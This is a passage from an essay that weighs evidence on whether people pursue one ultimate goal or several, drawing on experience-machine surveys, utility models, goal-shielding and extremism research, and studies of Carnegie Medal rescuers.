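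The result for health is the most striking but is hard to interpret. In a longer version of the question, Michael is healthy but grumpy and anxious, and would rate his happiness at 4 out of 10. Justin has a chronic disease and is in moderate pain several times a day, but he is cheerful and would rate his happiness at 8. A hedonist might turn down Justin's life because of the pain, or because she doubts that anyone in his position could stay so cheerful. Education is a better test because lacking it doesn't hurt in the same way, and about a third of the British respondents still preferred it to feeling satisfied. Satisfaction is not quite the same as pleasure, but when the short scenarios mentioned happiness instead of satisfaction, the share of British respondents choosing the happier life rose by only about seven percentage points.

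Some evidence points the other way. Adler and colleagues also describe a 2015 study in which Marc Fleurbaey and Hannes Schwandt asked Americans to think of feasible changes that would raise their own happiness scores. The results suggested that about 90% of people do try to maximise their happiness. But a person who has run out of easy ways to become happier can still care about other things.

Most of these choices were also imaginary. An exception is a 2014 study of American medical graduates, who rank the hospitals where they would like to train and are matched to one partly based on that ranking. Benjamin and his colleagues asked them how happy they expected to be at each of their top four hospitals, and how the four compared on features such as prestige and stress. These features had quite different weights in the graduates' real rankings than in their expected happiness. This is hard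 to explain if the graduates were only choosing the hospital where they expected to be happiest.

### The experience machine and the discovery pill

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a more extreme choice: whether to plug into a machine that can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Once inside, you forget that you plugged in. Everyone else can have a machine too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. In the 1974 version you plug in for two years at a time, and in a 1989 version for life. Someone who ultimately wanted only pleasant experiences should plug in.

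Most people say they would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the 1974 version of the scenario to 79 students in New Zealand, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 71% preferred reality in a shorter version.

Philosophers have mostly used the machine to argue about what is good for a person, which is a different question from what people want. Some answers that are irrelevant to the first question are evidence about the second. Some of Weijers's students said they couldn't plug in because they had responsibilities to others, and a philosopher in a later survey mentioned a husband and son. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that such answers break the rules of the thought experiment, because Nozick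 asks us to set other people's needs aside. But a psychological hedonist still has to explain them away. A woman who refuses because of her son appears to want something besides her own pleasant experiences, even if she has misread the instructions.

Other refusals are weaker evidence against hedonism. Weijers judged that 34% of the students who refused had rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down, which would worry a hedonist too. The Encyclopedia adds that people might refuse because the thought of plugging in is unpleasant now, just as some people avoid the dentist although going would spare them pain later. Refusing for that reason would still be hedonism, though a short-sighted kind.

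*Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* describes a conversation Yudkowsky had about a similar choice. The futurist Greg Stock had predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him that he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that real science couldn't compete because the pills would be so much more fun. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. He seems to have seen the fact that the pills might satisfy him completely as a reason to avoid them.

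Yudkowsky doesn't think discovery or art matters apart from people's experience. He would place no value on a screensaver producing beautiful pictures that nobody would ever see. In his view, a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it.

So the discovery and the joy are both necessary, and neither is just a means to the other. That is enough to reject hedonism. Yudkowsky also says he has many terminal values, including art, love, freedom and friendship, but the pill example shows at most that he wants one thing besides happiness. The example also relies on his own prediction of how he would respond to a hypothetical pill.

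### How much of the refusal is attachment to the familiar

People might refuse the machine simply because of *status quo bias*, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested testing for this by reversing Nozick's question and asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in.

In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American students to imagine learning that their whole lives so far had been simulated. Of the 24 who read that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, only 3 (13%) wanted to leave the simulation. It isn't fair to compare this result with the large majority who reject Nozick's machine, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, because almost anyone might prefer a pleasant simulation to a real prison, even someone who cares a great deal about reality.

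Of the other two groups, one read that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and the other read nothing about their real lives. About half of each group wanted to stay in the machine. That is far more than the roughly 16% who would enter Nozick's machine, so familiarity probably affects the choice. But this gives hedonism little support, because a student who would rather keep her simulated life than become a rich artist in Monaco is giving up both reality and, quite possibly, a more pleasant life.

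Basil Smith objected in 2011 that leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone you know. He put a similar question to a broader group in two countries, stressing that they would have to start their lives again in reality, and 71% chose to stay. Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may make status quo bias look bigger than it is. Someone who stays because she can't bear to leave her friends has a reason besides attachment to the status quo, even if her friends are simulated.

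Weijers tried to design a fairer test. He asked students whether a stranger called Boris should plug in permanently, when Boris had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. A small majority, 55%, thought he should. In a talk called *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers divided the 40-point difference between this result and the result for Nozick's version into three steps:

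| Change to the scenario | Fall in the share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Remove distracting details from Nozick's version | 16 points |
| Choose for a stranger instead of oneself | 12 points |
| Make the stranger someone who has already spent half his life in a machine | 12 points |

He tentatively put the effect of status quo bias at about 25 percentage points. Since 84% of his students had refused Nozick's machine, the bias would account for roughly three in ten refusals. The true figure could well be lower, because choosing for a stranger changes more than the status quo. You might refuse the machine because of your own family or ambitions, but advise Boris to enjoy himself because you know nothing about his. Splitting Boris's past between the two lives changes fewer other things, and it accounts for only 12 points.

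Weijers concludes that his fairer scenario gives no strong evidence either way about what is good for people. But the claim that people want only pleasure is supposed to be true of everyone, so it would be cast into serious doubt if even a fair number of the 45% who chose reality for Boris meant their answers. They were choosing for someone else, however, so their answers are only indirect evidence of what they want for themselves.

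In a 2018 survey, Weijers did ask American online workers about their own lives. With the distractions removed, 42% of 140 people said that accepting a permanent place in the machine would be the best thing for them. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already plugged into separate machines, and 68% of this group would accept. He took the increase to mean that reality loses about half its value without existing relationships. But life outside would also be lonelier, so a hedonist would be more inclined to plug in too. The people who still refused are harder for a hedonist to explain, because Weijers had told them that life in the machine was vastly more enjoyable.

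When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. A pill is less strange than a machine, which may explain part of the increase. The Encyclopedia points out that this pill also leaves people in touch with the world and changes only how they feel about it. Some of those who refuse the machine may therefore be willing to take artificial pleasure if they don't have to give up the rest of their lives for it. The other 47% did not choose the pleasure even though the pill would have left them in touch with the world.

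*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) discusses biases that might distort answers to Nozick's question, and tests a version in which a stranger chooses between two equally pleasant lives, only one of them real. More than 90% of participants said the stranger should choose the real one. But they couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would want to say. And since choosing the real life meant giving up no pleasure, even a very slight preference for reality would be enough to produce this result.

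De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the experience machine. If so, their refusals don't show that they want contact with reality for its own sake. But a person who turns down a more pleasant life because it is unfamiliar isn't maximising pleasure either, unless the change itself would distress her. She may just have a habit of leaving things as they are, rather than a second terminal goal.

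The happiness surveys raise a similar problem. *Better the devil you know* describes a survey of 4,000 people in Britain and the United States in which unhappy people were more likely to choose unhappy lives, and unhealthy people unhealthy ones. Adler and colleagues also found that people with children were less likely to choose the happier life. Parents may value family more because they have one, but it is just as possible that they had children because they already valued family, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

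### Lists of motives

Psychologists have also tried to list what people want. Shalom Schwartz asked people in many countries to rate dozens of values as guiding principles in their lives, and sorted the values into ten types. Pleasure, which he called hedonism, is only one of them. The others include achievement, security, tradition and benevolence. Steven Reiss used questionnaires to identify sixteen basic desires, including curiosity, status, order, family and vengeance, and he thought people want these things for their own sake.

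But their methods can't show that. Reiss relied on factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups answers that tend to rise and fall together across people. Two motives come out as separate when people's scores on one barely predict their scores on the other. But motives can vary separately and still serve the same end. Some holidaymakers care a lot about sun cream and others about raincoats, so a survey might well separate the two, although both groups just want to be comfortable outdoors. Factor analysis can also miss a terminal goal that everyone shares. If all respondents gave the same rating to being free from agony, the answers wouldn't vary and there would be nothing to group.

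Labeling some items as ends doesn't help much either. Schwartz's questionnaire listed goals separately from ways of behaving, following an earlier survey by Milton Rokeach that separated "terminal" from "instrumental" values. Schwartz found that the distinction made little difference to his results. People can rate "wealth" as very important without asking themselves what they want it for.

Aristotle's check would be to ask whether someone who wants status would still want it if it brought no money, safety or pleasure. A 2014 survey by Benjamin and his colleagues came a little closer to this than a list of ratings can. As Adler and colleagues describe it, the survey covered 136 aspects of life and made respondents choose between options that improved different ones. Happiness, health, family, security, morality, meaning and freedom of choice all carried relatively large weights. But someone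 who chooses more security over more fun may still want security for peace of mind. The 2012 study is better evidence, despite its shorter list, because it tested whether purpose and family still mattered after accounting for happiness.

### How people acquire new ends

Even if a person took up all her goals for the sake of one original goal, as a monist might argue, she could still come to want some of them for their own sake. Mill's miser is one example. In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher David Schmidtz explains how this can happen even when a person chooses the goal deliberately. He describes Kate, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but badly wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon to solve this problem, but in time she pursues surgery for its own sake.

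Schmidtz calls Kate's wish to settle on a career a *maieutic* end, from the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have another end. He separates her reason for choosing surgery from her reason for pursuing it. She chose it because she wanted a career, and once she has one, she has nothing left to do to achieve that goal. She can still want to be a surgeon long after she has forgotten how anxious she was to choose a career.

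Schmidtz argues that Kate can be glad to have a career while aiming at something else when she operates. He is replying to the possible objection that she still wants a career and operates on people to keep it. He says a thing can be valuable to us without being something we are trying to get. His car is valuable to him, but he would pursue it only if the parking brake failed and it started rolling down a hill.

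Schmidtz accepts that some people keep pursuing a career for the reason they chose it. Which people do so is an empirical question, and he offers examples rather than data. He may have encouraged his own love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but he doubts that he would stop wanting to write when he retired. Similarly, a retired carpenter who still makes chairs and gives them away is no longer doing it for the wages.

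Schmidtz also thinks that we did not choose all of our ends. Most people find that they want to survive and to be good at what they do. An adult may therefore have some ends she was born with and others she acquired later, and she can acquire a new one without giving up the old ones.

Some people adopt one objective for life, sometimes called a life goal, such as relieving poverty or being a good parent. They want it for its own sake, look for better ways to achieve it, try not to lose interest in it, and pursue it wherever they can. A doctor who works hard to save patients but never thinks about saving lives outside the hospital cares about saving lives, but has not made it a life goal in this sense.

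Devotion to a life goal is probably the closest that ordinary life comes to monism, but it usually falls short. People can have more than one life goal, and even someone with only one still gets hungry and lonely, and may abandon the goal if it requires too much sacrifice. If someone devoted to a cause spends an evening with an old friend when she could have been raising money for it, the monist has to say that she was only resting so that she could do more work. That may be true on some evenings, but few people are so single-minded that it would be true of all of them.

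### Whether people know what they want

Most of this evidence depends on what people say about themselves, and they may not know their ultimate goals. Most people get by without ever listing them. Someone who spends weekends working may still name family and friendship when asked, because those are respectable answers.

People's behaviour also depends heavily on their circumstances. In a 1973 study by John Darley and Daniel Batson, seminary students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. About 63% of those with plenty of time offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. The psychologists Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett estimated that someone's personality traits or past behaviour correlate at most 0.3 with what they do in a new situation, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation.

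These doubts are most serious for precise claims about what people value and how much they value it. Benjamin and colleagues found that an aspect of life got a larger weight when it came earlier in the questionnaire, so 0.12 is not a reliable estimate of the true weight of a sense of purpose. Answers about the experience machine are even less reliable, because people are predicting what they would do in a situation nobody has been in.

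The doubts do much less to support monism. The seminary students may well have wanted both to help and to be on time, with the hurry deciding which they did. (Some may have been too rushed to take in that the man needed help, in which case their behaviour says little about their goals.)

The mismatches between happiness and choice are also hard to explain by poor self-knowledge alone, because random mistakes would not favour money so consistently. A hedonist could say that people have learned to repeat that money doesn't buy happiness, while privately expecting that it will. That might explain the choice between sleep and salary, but not why a sense of purpose and their families' happiness also influenced the students' choices.

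## How several goals combine into one choice, and how one can take over

The seminary students who were running late could not both help the man in the doorway and be on time, so each had to choose. A monist could argue that the ability to make such choices shows that people have only one terminal goal. On this view, a student can weigh helping against punctuality only by comparing them on a common measure. Both must then be ways of getting more of whatever the measure tracks, which is what the student ultimately wants.

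This argument is wrong because a measure used to compare goals is not itself a goal. People can compare flour and sugar by weight, but they don't bake cakes for the sake of weight. The argument also depends on people always weighing their goals, but they can choose in other ways. Weighing and these other ways of choosing can each make someone with many goals look as if she has only one.

### Weighing goals against each other

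The simplest way to combine goals is a weighted sum. Suppose Ana enjoys both music lessons and tennis for their own sake, and has ten coins to spend on them at one coin an hour. Her utility function is 2x + y, where x is hours of music and y is hours of tennis. Each coin adds 2 to her utility if spent on music and 1 if spent on tennis, however much of either she has already had, so she spends all ten on music.

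Ben has the same ten coins, but his utility function is 2 ln x + ln y. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra hour adds less utility than the one before, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Extra music adds utility at a rate of 2/x and extra tennis at a rate of 1/y. Ben does best when these rates are equal, which happens when x is twice y, so he spends his ten coins on about 6.7 hours of music and 3.3 of tennis.

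Now suppose the price of music rises to three coins an hour. A coin spent on music adds only 2/3 to Ana's utility, while a coin spent on tennis still adds 1, so she gives up music completely. Ben still spends 6.7 coins on music, but they buy him only 2.2 hours.

| | Music costs 1 coin | Music costs 3 coins |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (2x + y) | 10 hours of music, no tennis | No music, 10 hours of tennis |
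| Ben (2 ln x + ln y) | 6.7 hours of music, 3.3 of tennis | 2.2 hours of music, 3.3 of tennis |

Anyone who had watched Ana only at the first price would have thought she cared about nothing but music. Spending everything on one thing does not show that a person has a single goal. If she had kept buying only music at every price, that would have been evidence that she did not want tennis at all. How strong the evidence is depends on the range of prices. Ana switches when the price passes two coins because she gives music twice the weight of tennis, but with a thousand times the weight she would not have switched until it passed a thousand. (Researchers have used rising prices in this way to study animals' demand for drugs and brain stimulation.)

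Most people probably resemble Ben more than Ana, at least in valuing a thing less when they already have plenty of it. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, trace this idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who used it in 1738 to explain a puzzle about gambling. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds 50 cents to the average winnings, which are therefore infinite, yet people will not pay even $10 to play. If utility is the logarithm of money, the game is worth only $2 to someone who has no other money. Hayden and Niv point out that a curve that fits what people will pay for this game does not fit their other choices, so Ben's formula is only an illustration, not a law of psychology.

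Diminishing returns usually make people divide their time among several goals, but they can also make one goal outweigh the rest for a while. In Ben's formula, a few minutes of tennis become enormously valuable when he has had almost none. Similarly, air matters more than anything else to the swimmer trapped under water because he has so little of it, but once he reaches the surface, another breath is worth almost nothing to him.

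### Choosing without weighing

A person who gives music lexical priority over tennis would never trade any music for tennis, so she would spend all ten coins on music at any price. A person who wanted only music would do the same, so we couldn't tell the two apart by changing prices. We would have to offer each of them an hour of tennis without their giving up any music. The first would accept, while the second would have no reason to.

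Few people rank their goals this strictly, but many use shortcuts that have a similar effect. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) describes the priority heuristic, in which a person compares options on the most important attribute and picks the better one if the difference is large enough. Otherwise, she moves on to the next attribute. Suppose a woman looking for a flat compares rents first, and takes the cheaper flat if it saves her at least $200 a month. We may learn nothing from her choice about how much she wants a garden, though she would have chosen the flat with a garden if the rents had been closer. The heuristic can also explain the choices that many people make in Allais's problem.

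People can also switch goals with the situation. Imagine an animal that normally wants to play, wants food when its blood sugar is low, and wants to run when it is in danger. If it is both in danger and low on blood sugar, it freezes. Natural selection may have favoured these rules because they usually kept the animal's ancestors alive, but the animal is not trying to maximise survival or anything else. It never scores play and food and compares the results. If the danger lasted all day, it would run or freeze all day, and an observer might conclude that it cared only about safety.

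Similarly, people may switch from sorbet to fries when they are hungry rather than thirsty. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) uses this example to argue that a change of preference need not be irrational or puzzling. It also does not require a common scale for hunger and thirst, because only one of them may matter at the time.

When several goals matter at once, a person could simply count how many of them favour each option. Walasek and Brown show how this can go wrong with three apartments:

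| | Location | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Apartment 2 | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Apartment 3 | Worst | Middle | Best |

Suppose someone prefers whichever of two apartments is better on at least two of location, size and rent. Apartment 1 beats Apartment 2 on location and size, Apartment 2 beats Apartment 3 on location and rent, and Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on rent and size, so the preferences form a circle. Majority voting among three candidates can produce the same problem. This person has three definite goals but no utility function, because no set of numbers can give the preferred apartment the higher score in every pair.

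### Whether goals share a common measure

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that we can compare two things only with respect to some value, which she calls a covering value. Walasek and Brown add a more controversial claim, that no single covering value applies to all choices. Suppose a university has two candidates for a job. One has an h-index (a measure of research output based on citations) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7. If the university cares about both research and teaching, Walasek and Brown think nothing can settle whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. Research and teaching are then incommensurable, meaning there is no higher scale on which to measure both.

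They support this view with evidence that people are bad at putting consistent prices on things such as health and safety. For example, how much people will pay to relieve pain depends strongly on how much money they have available. That alone is weak evidence, because even someone with perfectly consistent values might pay more when she had more to spend. It is harder to explain, if people's values are consistent, why their preference between two options can reverse when someone adds a third.

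The psychologist Jonathan Baron has objected that some choices between very different goods are easy. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. Walasek and Brown reply that she could decide this without trading anything off, for instance by following a rule that ignores tiny risks. But she might well refuse the same risk if the treatment only cured a mild headache. The rule would then have to ignore larger risks for worse illnesses, and such a rule would be very hard to distinguish from a trade-off. People probably do trade off quite different goods, though often at rough and unstable rates.

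Neither commensurability nor incommensurability supports monism. A person with two incommensurable terminal goals has at least two, and a person who can measure all her goals on one scale may still have several terminal goals, as Ana does.

Neuroscientists have looked for such a scale in the brain. To find where the brain values different kinds of reward, Levy and Glimcher (2011), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, asked people who had gone without food and water to make risky choices involving those rewards. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a review of this research, describes an experiment by Chib and colleagues that found one region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, whose activity reflected how much people valued money, trinkets and snacks. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, pooled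 206 brain-imaging studies of how much people value different options. Sripada adds that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum can predict the rates at which people exchange one good for another.

Hayden and Niv doubt that this activity represents value on a common scale, because it could also reflect attention or the vigour with which someone is about to act. They cite the economist Milton Friedman's comparison with a billiards player, who makes excellent shots as if he understood geometry but may not. They also point out that some people spend a long time comparing brands of tuna, although their time is worth much more than the money they save. If the brain automatically converted time and money into the same units, these shoppers should easily see the waste.

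Sripada replies that a common scale can affect choices even when people do not consult it while choosing. Someone may act from habit without comparing the options, but may have formed that habit through learning that added up different kinds of reward, such as food and safety. People also seem to learn which shortcuts work best in which situations. Sripada accepts that a person using a shortcut does not directly compare the overall value of the options, and that much of the evidence remains contested.

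Even if Sripada is right, the theory does not support monism. In the learning models he describes, an agent has several "intrinsic aims", such as nourishment and safety, each with its own weight. This is Ana's formula with more terms. In *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, Rolls (2021) distinguishes putting rewards on a common scale from converting them into a common currency. His group found that a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand activated the orbitofrontal cortex over the same range. This would make the two rewards easy to compare, but Rolls argues that the brain must still represent each separately to act. Someone who knew only that one option scored 8 and the other 5 would not know whether to take a drink or warm her hands.

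### How one goal crowds out the others

A goal can also take over by making a person think less about her other goals. *Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002) reports six studies of this effect, which it calls goal shielding. When people had an active goal in their minds that they were committed to, their other goals came to mind less easily. The strength of the effect depended on their commitment and on traits such as anxiety, tenacity and the desire for definite answers.

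Shielding was stronger against goals that served the same larger purpose as the active goal, and weaker against goals that helped achieve the active goal. For example, a student revising for an exam to get into medical school might forget about volunteering at a hospital, which would also help her application. She would be less likely to forget about sleep, because she needs it to revise well.

Goal shielding shows that people can have goals they are not thinking about. A novelist who forgets her friends while finishing a book may still care about them. Shielding must be incomplete, or she would not notice if her kitchen caught fire. *Internal security vs. external options*, a paper on goal shielding at work, describes evidence that people are less likely to suppress goals they see as necessities than goals that express their hopes or ideals. Shielding does not prove that people have several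 terminal goals, since the student might want both the exam result and the volunteering only as means to a career.

Psychologists disagree about how this happens. In *Whither Inhibition?*, Werner, Inzlicht and Ford (2022) say that there is little consensus on what inhibition is after a century of debate, and suggest treating it as a result people achieve rather than as a mental process. This is more of a problem for explanations of goal shielding than for the finding that people's other goals come to mind less easily.

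The theory of motivational imbalance deals with more lasting and extreme cases. In *On the psychology of extremism*, Kruglanski, Szumowska and colleagues (2020) argue that people normally avoid actions that serve one need but harm another. For example, a lawyer who wants to succeed but also wants to see her children will not work every evening. In a state of imbalance, one need becomes so dominant that it crowds out the rest, and the person becomes willing to do things that her other needs would have ruled out.

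In *The Call of the Wild* (2021), Kruglanski, Szumowska and Kopetz propose that the same mechanism underlies both admirable and destructive extremes. *Living on the Edge*, an article about the theory from the psychology society ISSEP, gives examples ranging from terrorists to Nobel laureates. Each of these people has one concern that has come to matter more to them than all others, though they may still have those other concerns.

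Overwork is a more ordinary example. *Ambition and extreme behavior*, which applies the theory to ambitious people, cites a finding that people who scored higher on workaholism were less satisfied with their family, friends and community. If work were their only goal, they would have no reason to mind a poor family life unless it interfered with their work. Their dissatisfaction suggests they still want other things, although some may have started working long hours because they were already unhappy at home.

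Kruglanski (2018), in *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession*, says that one need typically dominates only briefly in other animals but can dominate much longer in people. His main example is violent extremism, where he thinks the dominant need is for significance, the desire to matter and be respected. A story that presents violence as the way to earn respect can keep this need dominant, especially if trusted friends and relatives believe it too. Even so, Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues, in *To the Fringe and Back*, say that few people sustain this imbalance between needs because it is hard to maintain. We would expect this if their other needs had not gone away.

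The theory would be circular if the only evidence that a need had become dominant were the extreme behaviour it was meant to explain. Szumowska, Kruglanski and Kopetz (2023) partly address this problem in *Extremism and the Extreme Personality*. They argue that some people are more prone to imbalance than others, and cite evidence that this trait predicts extreme thoughts, feelings and behaviour.

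### Choosing one purpose for life

Some people keep the same main purpose for decades without being in a crisis. *The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) proposes a mathematical model of how this could happen. In the model, an "ultimate value" is an abstract aim or rule that a person follows in every kind of situation, such as "conquer land" or "do not lie". People adopt ultimate values because they tend to lead to "basic values", which are experiences that feel good or bad more or less from birth. These include food, pain, the admiration of others and the sight of someone else in pain.

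Rigoli imagines Alexander the Great choosing between a life of conquest, one of philosophy and one of luxury. Each would lead him to do different things on the battlefield, in the palace and in the public square. The numbers, which Rigoli invented for illustration, are the chances that each action will be rewarding:

| | Battlefield | Palace | Public square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Charge the enemy, 0.9 | Motivate the nobles, 0.4 | Parade, 0.9 |
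| Philosophy | Flee, 0.2 | Talk to philosophers, 0.4 | Talk to philosophers, 0.5 |
| Luxury | Flee, 0.2 | Drink, 0.6 | Court women, 0.3 |

The model then assumes that Alexander gets a reward and uses Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to calculate the probability that he was following each way of life. If he starts with no preference and expects to spend equal time in each place, conquest gets a probability of 0.5 and the other two get 0.25 each, because the rows add up to 2.2, 1.1 and 1.1. Rigoli's own figures are 0.7 for conquest, 0.1 for philosophy and 0.2 for luxury, because the model also allows for how attractive each life seemed beforehand and how often Alexander expects to be in each place.

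Alexander adopts the life with the highest probability and follows it everywhere. He pursues conquest even in the palace, where drinking would bring him more reward. Rigoli suggests that people evolved to choose this way because following one general rule is much easier than working out the best action in every situation. He also suggests that people pursue a purpose more vigorously when it is further ahead of the alternatives.

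In this model, Alexander first chooses conquest because it leads to things like admiration, but then comes to want it for its own sake, much as Kate did with surgery. Herd, Read and colleagues, in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, describe a similar case, in which a Christian loses his faith but still thinks helping the poor is worthwhile. They think this happens because a goal that people associate with an existing reward can become rewarding in itself.

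Rigoli's model assumes that people have only one ultimate value, so it is not evidence that they do. He acknowledges this, and says that all the available values might instead influence behaviour in proportion to their probabilities. Luxury would then have a fifth of the influence on what Alexander does, whereas the original model gives it none. The probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 are the same in both versions, and only the rule for turning them into action differs.

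Even in the original version, a person has other terminal goals besides the chosen purpose. Rigoli says people sometimes eat to be fit for battle but sometimes value a good meal in itself. He also describes a man whose ultimate value is his family but who feels an overwhelming desire for alcohol when something reminds him of drinking. Strong reminders of the palace could likewise turn Alexander from conquest to luxury.

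### How to distinguish dominance from a single goal

When one goal is merely dominant, a person's other goals would still affect her choices under different conditions. To find out whether she has other goals, we need to see what she does when conditions change, or have good reason to predict it. For example, Ana buys tennis when music becomes expensive, and the swimmer thinks of his daughter again once he can breathe. A person with only one terminal goal might change her methods then, but would still pursue the same goal.

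Some goals would stay dominant however the trade-offs changed, so the most useful test is to offer the person something that doesn't set back the main goal at all. Suppose Alexander could save a sick childhood friend with a single word, without any effect on his campaigns. If he says the word, he wants something besides conquest. The friend must not be a useful general, or Alexander might save him for the sake of the army. The offer should also come when Alexander has time to think, because in the middle of a battle he might ignore it even if he loved his friend.

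People's reactions to loss can also show whether they have more than one goal. If conquest were Alexander's only goal, a general's death would matter to him only because it made conquest harder, and an equally good replacement would make up for it completely. If he still grieved after finding a better general, he must have cared about the man he lost as well as about conquest.

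## People who risk their lives for others

The Carnegie Hero Fund in Pittsburgh gives a medal to civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to save someone else's. The industrialist Andrew Carnegie founded it in 1904, and by September 2026 it had honoured 10,597 people, according to MyNewsLA's *Stanton Man Posthumously Awarded Carnegie Medal for Heroism* (2026).

The man in that headline, Glen Sprowl, was sitting outside a bar in California in 2023 when a gunman opened fire inside. Sprowl tried to rally others to go after the gunman, and kept going towards him with only a pocketknife. The gunman killed him with a shotgun. Stopping the gunman may seem to have been the only thing Sprowl wanted during those few minutes.

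### Who receives the Carnegie Medal

The Carnegie Hero Fund receives about 800 nominations a year and honours about 11% of them. Its *Award Consideration Process* requires that rescuers take the risk knowingly and voluntarily, and that nothing has dulled their sense of the danger. People who have a duty to protect the victim qualify only if they go beyond it. The medallists are a good group in which to look for self-sacrifice because the rules exclude people who failed to notice the danger.

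About 20% of Carnegie Medals are posthumous. The Carnegie Hero Fund's *Year in Review* lists 15 deaths among the 69 people honoured in 2025. *Hero Fund recognizes 18 people with Carnegie Medal for Heroism* (Phraner, 2026) describes a group of recipients, six of whom died, five by drowning.

These figures overstate the danger of an ordinary rescue, because easy rescues don't earn medals. An older version of the rules, which CBS News reproduced, also made rescuers from the victim's immediate family eligible only if they died or were severely injured, which would raise the share of deaths further. Three of the six who died in Phraner's group were trying to save their own child or brother.

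### How medallists describe their decisions

Rescuers who survive can say what they were thinking. Rand and Epstein (2014), in *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, searched news reports for interviews with people who had received the medal between 1998 and 2012, and found 51 who had explained how they came to act. The researchers cut most of what each rescuer said about the events, leaving mainly what they said about the decision.

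They then asked 312 people online to rate statements from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). For comparison, they mixed in statements from other people about a time when intuition or careful reasoning had worked out well for them. They also used software to look for words that suggest a person was holding herself back.

| Statements | Number | Average rating | Share with words of restraint |
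|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie medallists | 51 | 2.6 | 13.5% |
| People who followed their intuition | 25 | 2.8 | 8% |
| People who reasoned carefully | 25 | 6.2 | 40% |

The medallists' statements were very similar to the intuitive ones. To check whether the medallists had lacked time to think, Rand and Epstein asked another 106 people to read accounts of the rescues and estimate how long each rescuer had before it was too late. In 36 of the 51 cases, the typical estimate was at least a minute. The statements from those 36 rescues were still much more intuitive than the reasoned ones, and rescuers with more time did not describe noticeably more thought.

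Rand and Epstein admit that these statements may not show how the rescuers decided. Reporters chose whom to interview and what to print, and people may misremember such a shocking event. There are no statements from the rescuers who died, who may have faced worse odds or thought about them differently. A woman who carefully weighed her chances might also, out of modesty, tell a reporter that she just did what anyone would do. And people who thought it over and decided not to help never got a medal, so the study can't measure how often thinking leads people to help.

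At least one medallist knew he might be killed. Kermit Kubitz, who was 60, fought a man who had stabbed a girl in a bakery. He recalled thinking that he had to get the man out of the door, and also "oh my God, this guy could kill me, too". The man stabbed him in the ribs.

### What jumping into a river reveals

Suppose a woman sees a child struggling in a river. If she stays on the bank, she will certainly survive, and the child has a 0.1 chance of surviving. If she jumps in, her own chance falls to 0.8 and the child's rises to 0.7. Let *r* be the value she places on her own life and *c* the value she places on the child's, and suppose that she cares about nothing else here. The expected utilities are:

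- Staying on the bank: 1 × *r* + 0.1 × *c*
- Jumping in: 0.8 × *r* + 0.7 × *c*

Jumping lowers her expected value by 0.2*r* and raises it by 0.6*c*, so it is worth it if *c* is more than a third of *r*. If she jumps after weighing these odds, she values the child's life more than a third as much as her own. She might value it a hundred times as much as her own, but she would also jump if she valued her own life two and a half times as much as the child's.

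So a rescue shows the least that someone must care about another person, not that she cares about nothing else. That minimum depends on the odds as she sees them. If she is a confident swimmer who puts her own risk of dying at 1 in 100, she need only value the child's life at more than a sixtieth of her own. The Carnegie investigators check that a rescuer knew about the danger, but they can hardly measure how great he thought it was. The minimum also depends on how much the rescuer values his own life, so a man who has lost interest in living might jump with very little concern for the child.

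This picture assumes that people care about others to varying degrees, and there is some direct evidence that they do. In *Social discounting of pain*, participants chose between pain for themselves and pain for someone else. If they had cared equally about both, they would have given the pain to the other person half the time. They gave it to the other person 40% of the time when that person was the one closest to them, 50% for the fifth closest, and 57% for the forty-fifth.

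A rescuer's behavior is more revealing once her own safety no longer competes with the rescue. Phraner describes a case very similar to the example. In 2024 Sadia Khan, a researcher in Ottawa, went into a river after a six-year-old boy. The current carried them about 300 feet over rocks before she wedged her feet and pushed him onto a dry rock. Then she pulled herself up next to him. If the boy's safety had been her only goal, she would have had no reason to climb out, except perhaps to look after him until help came.

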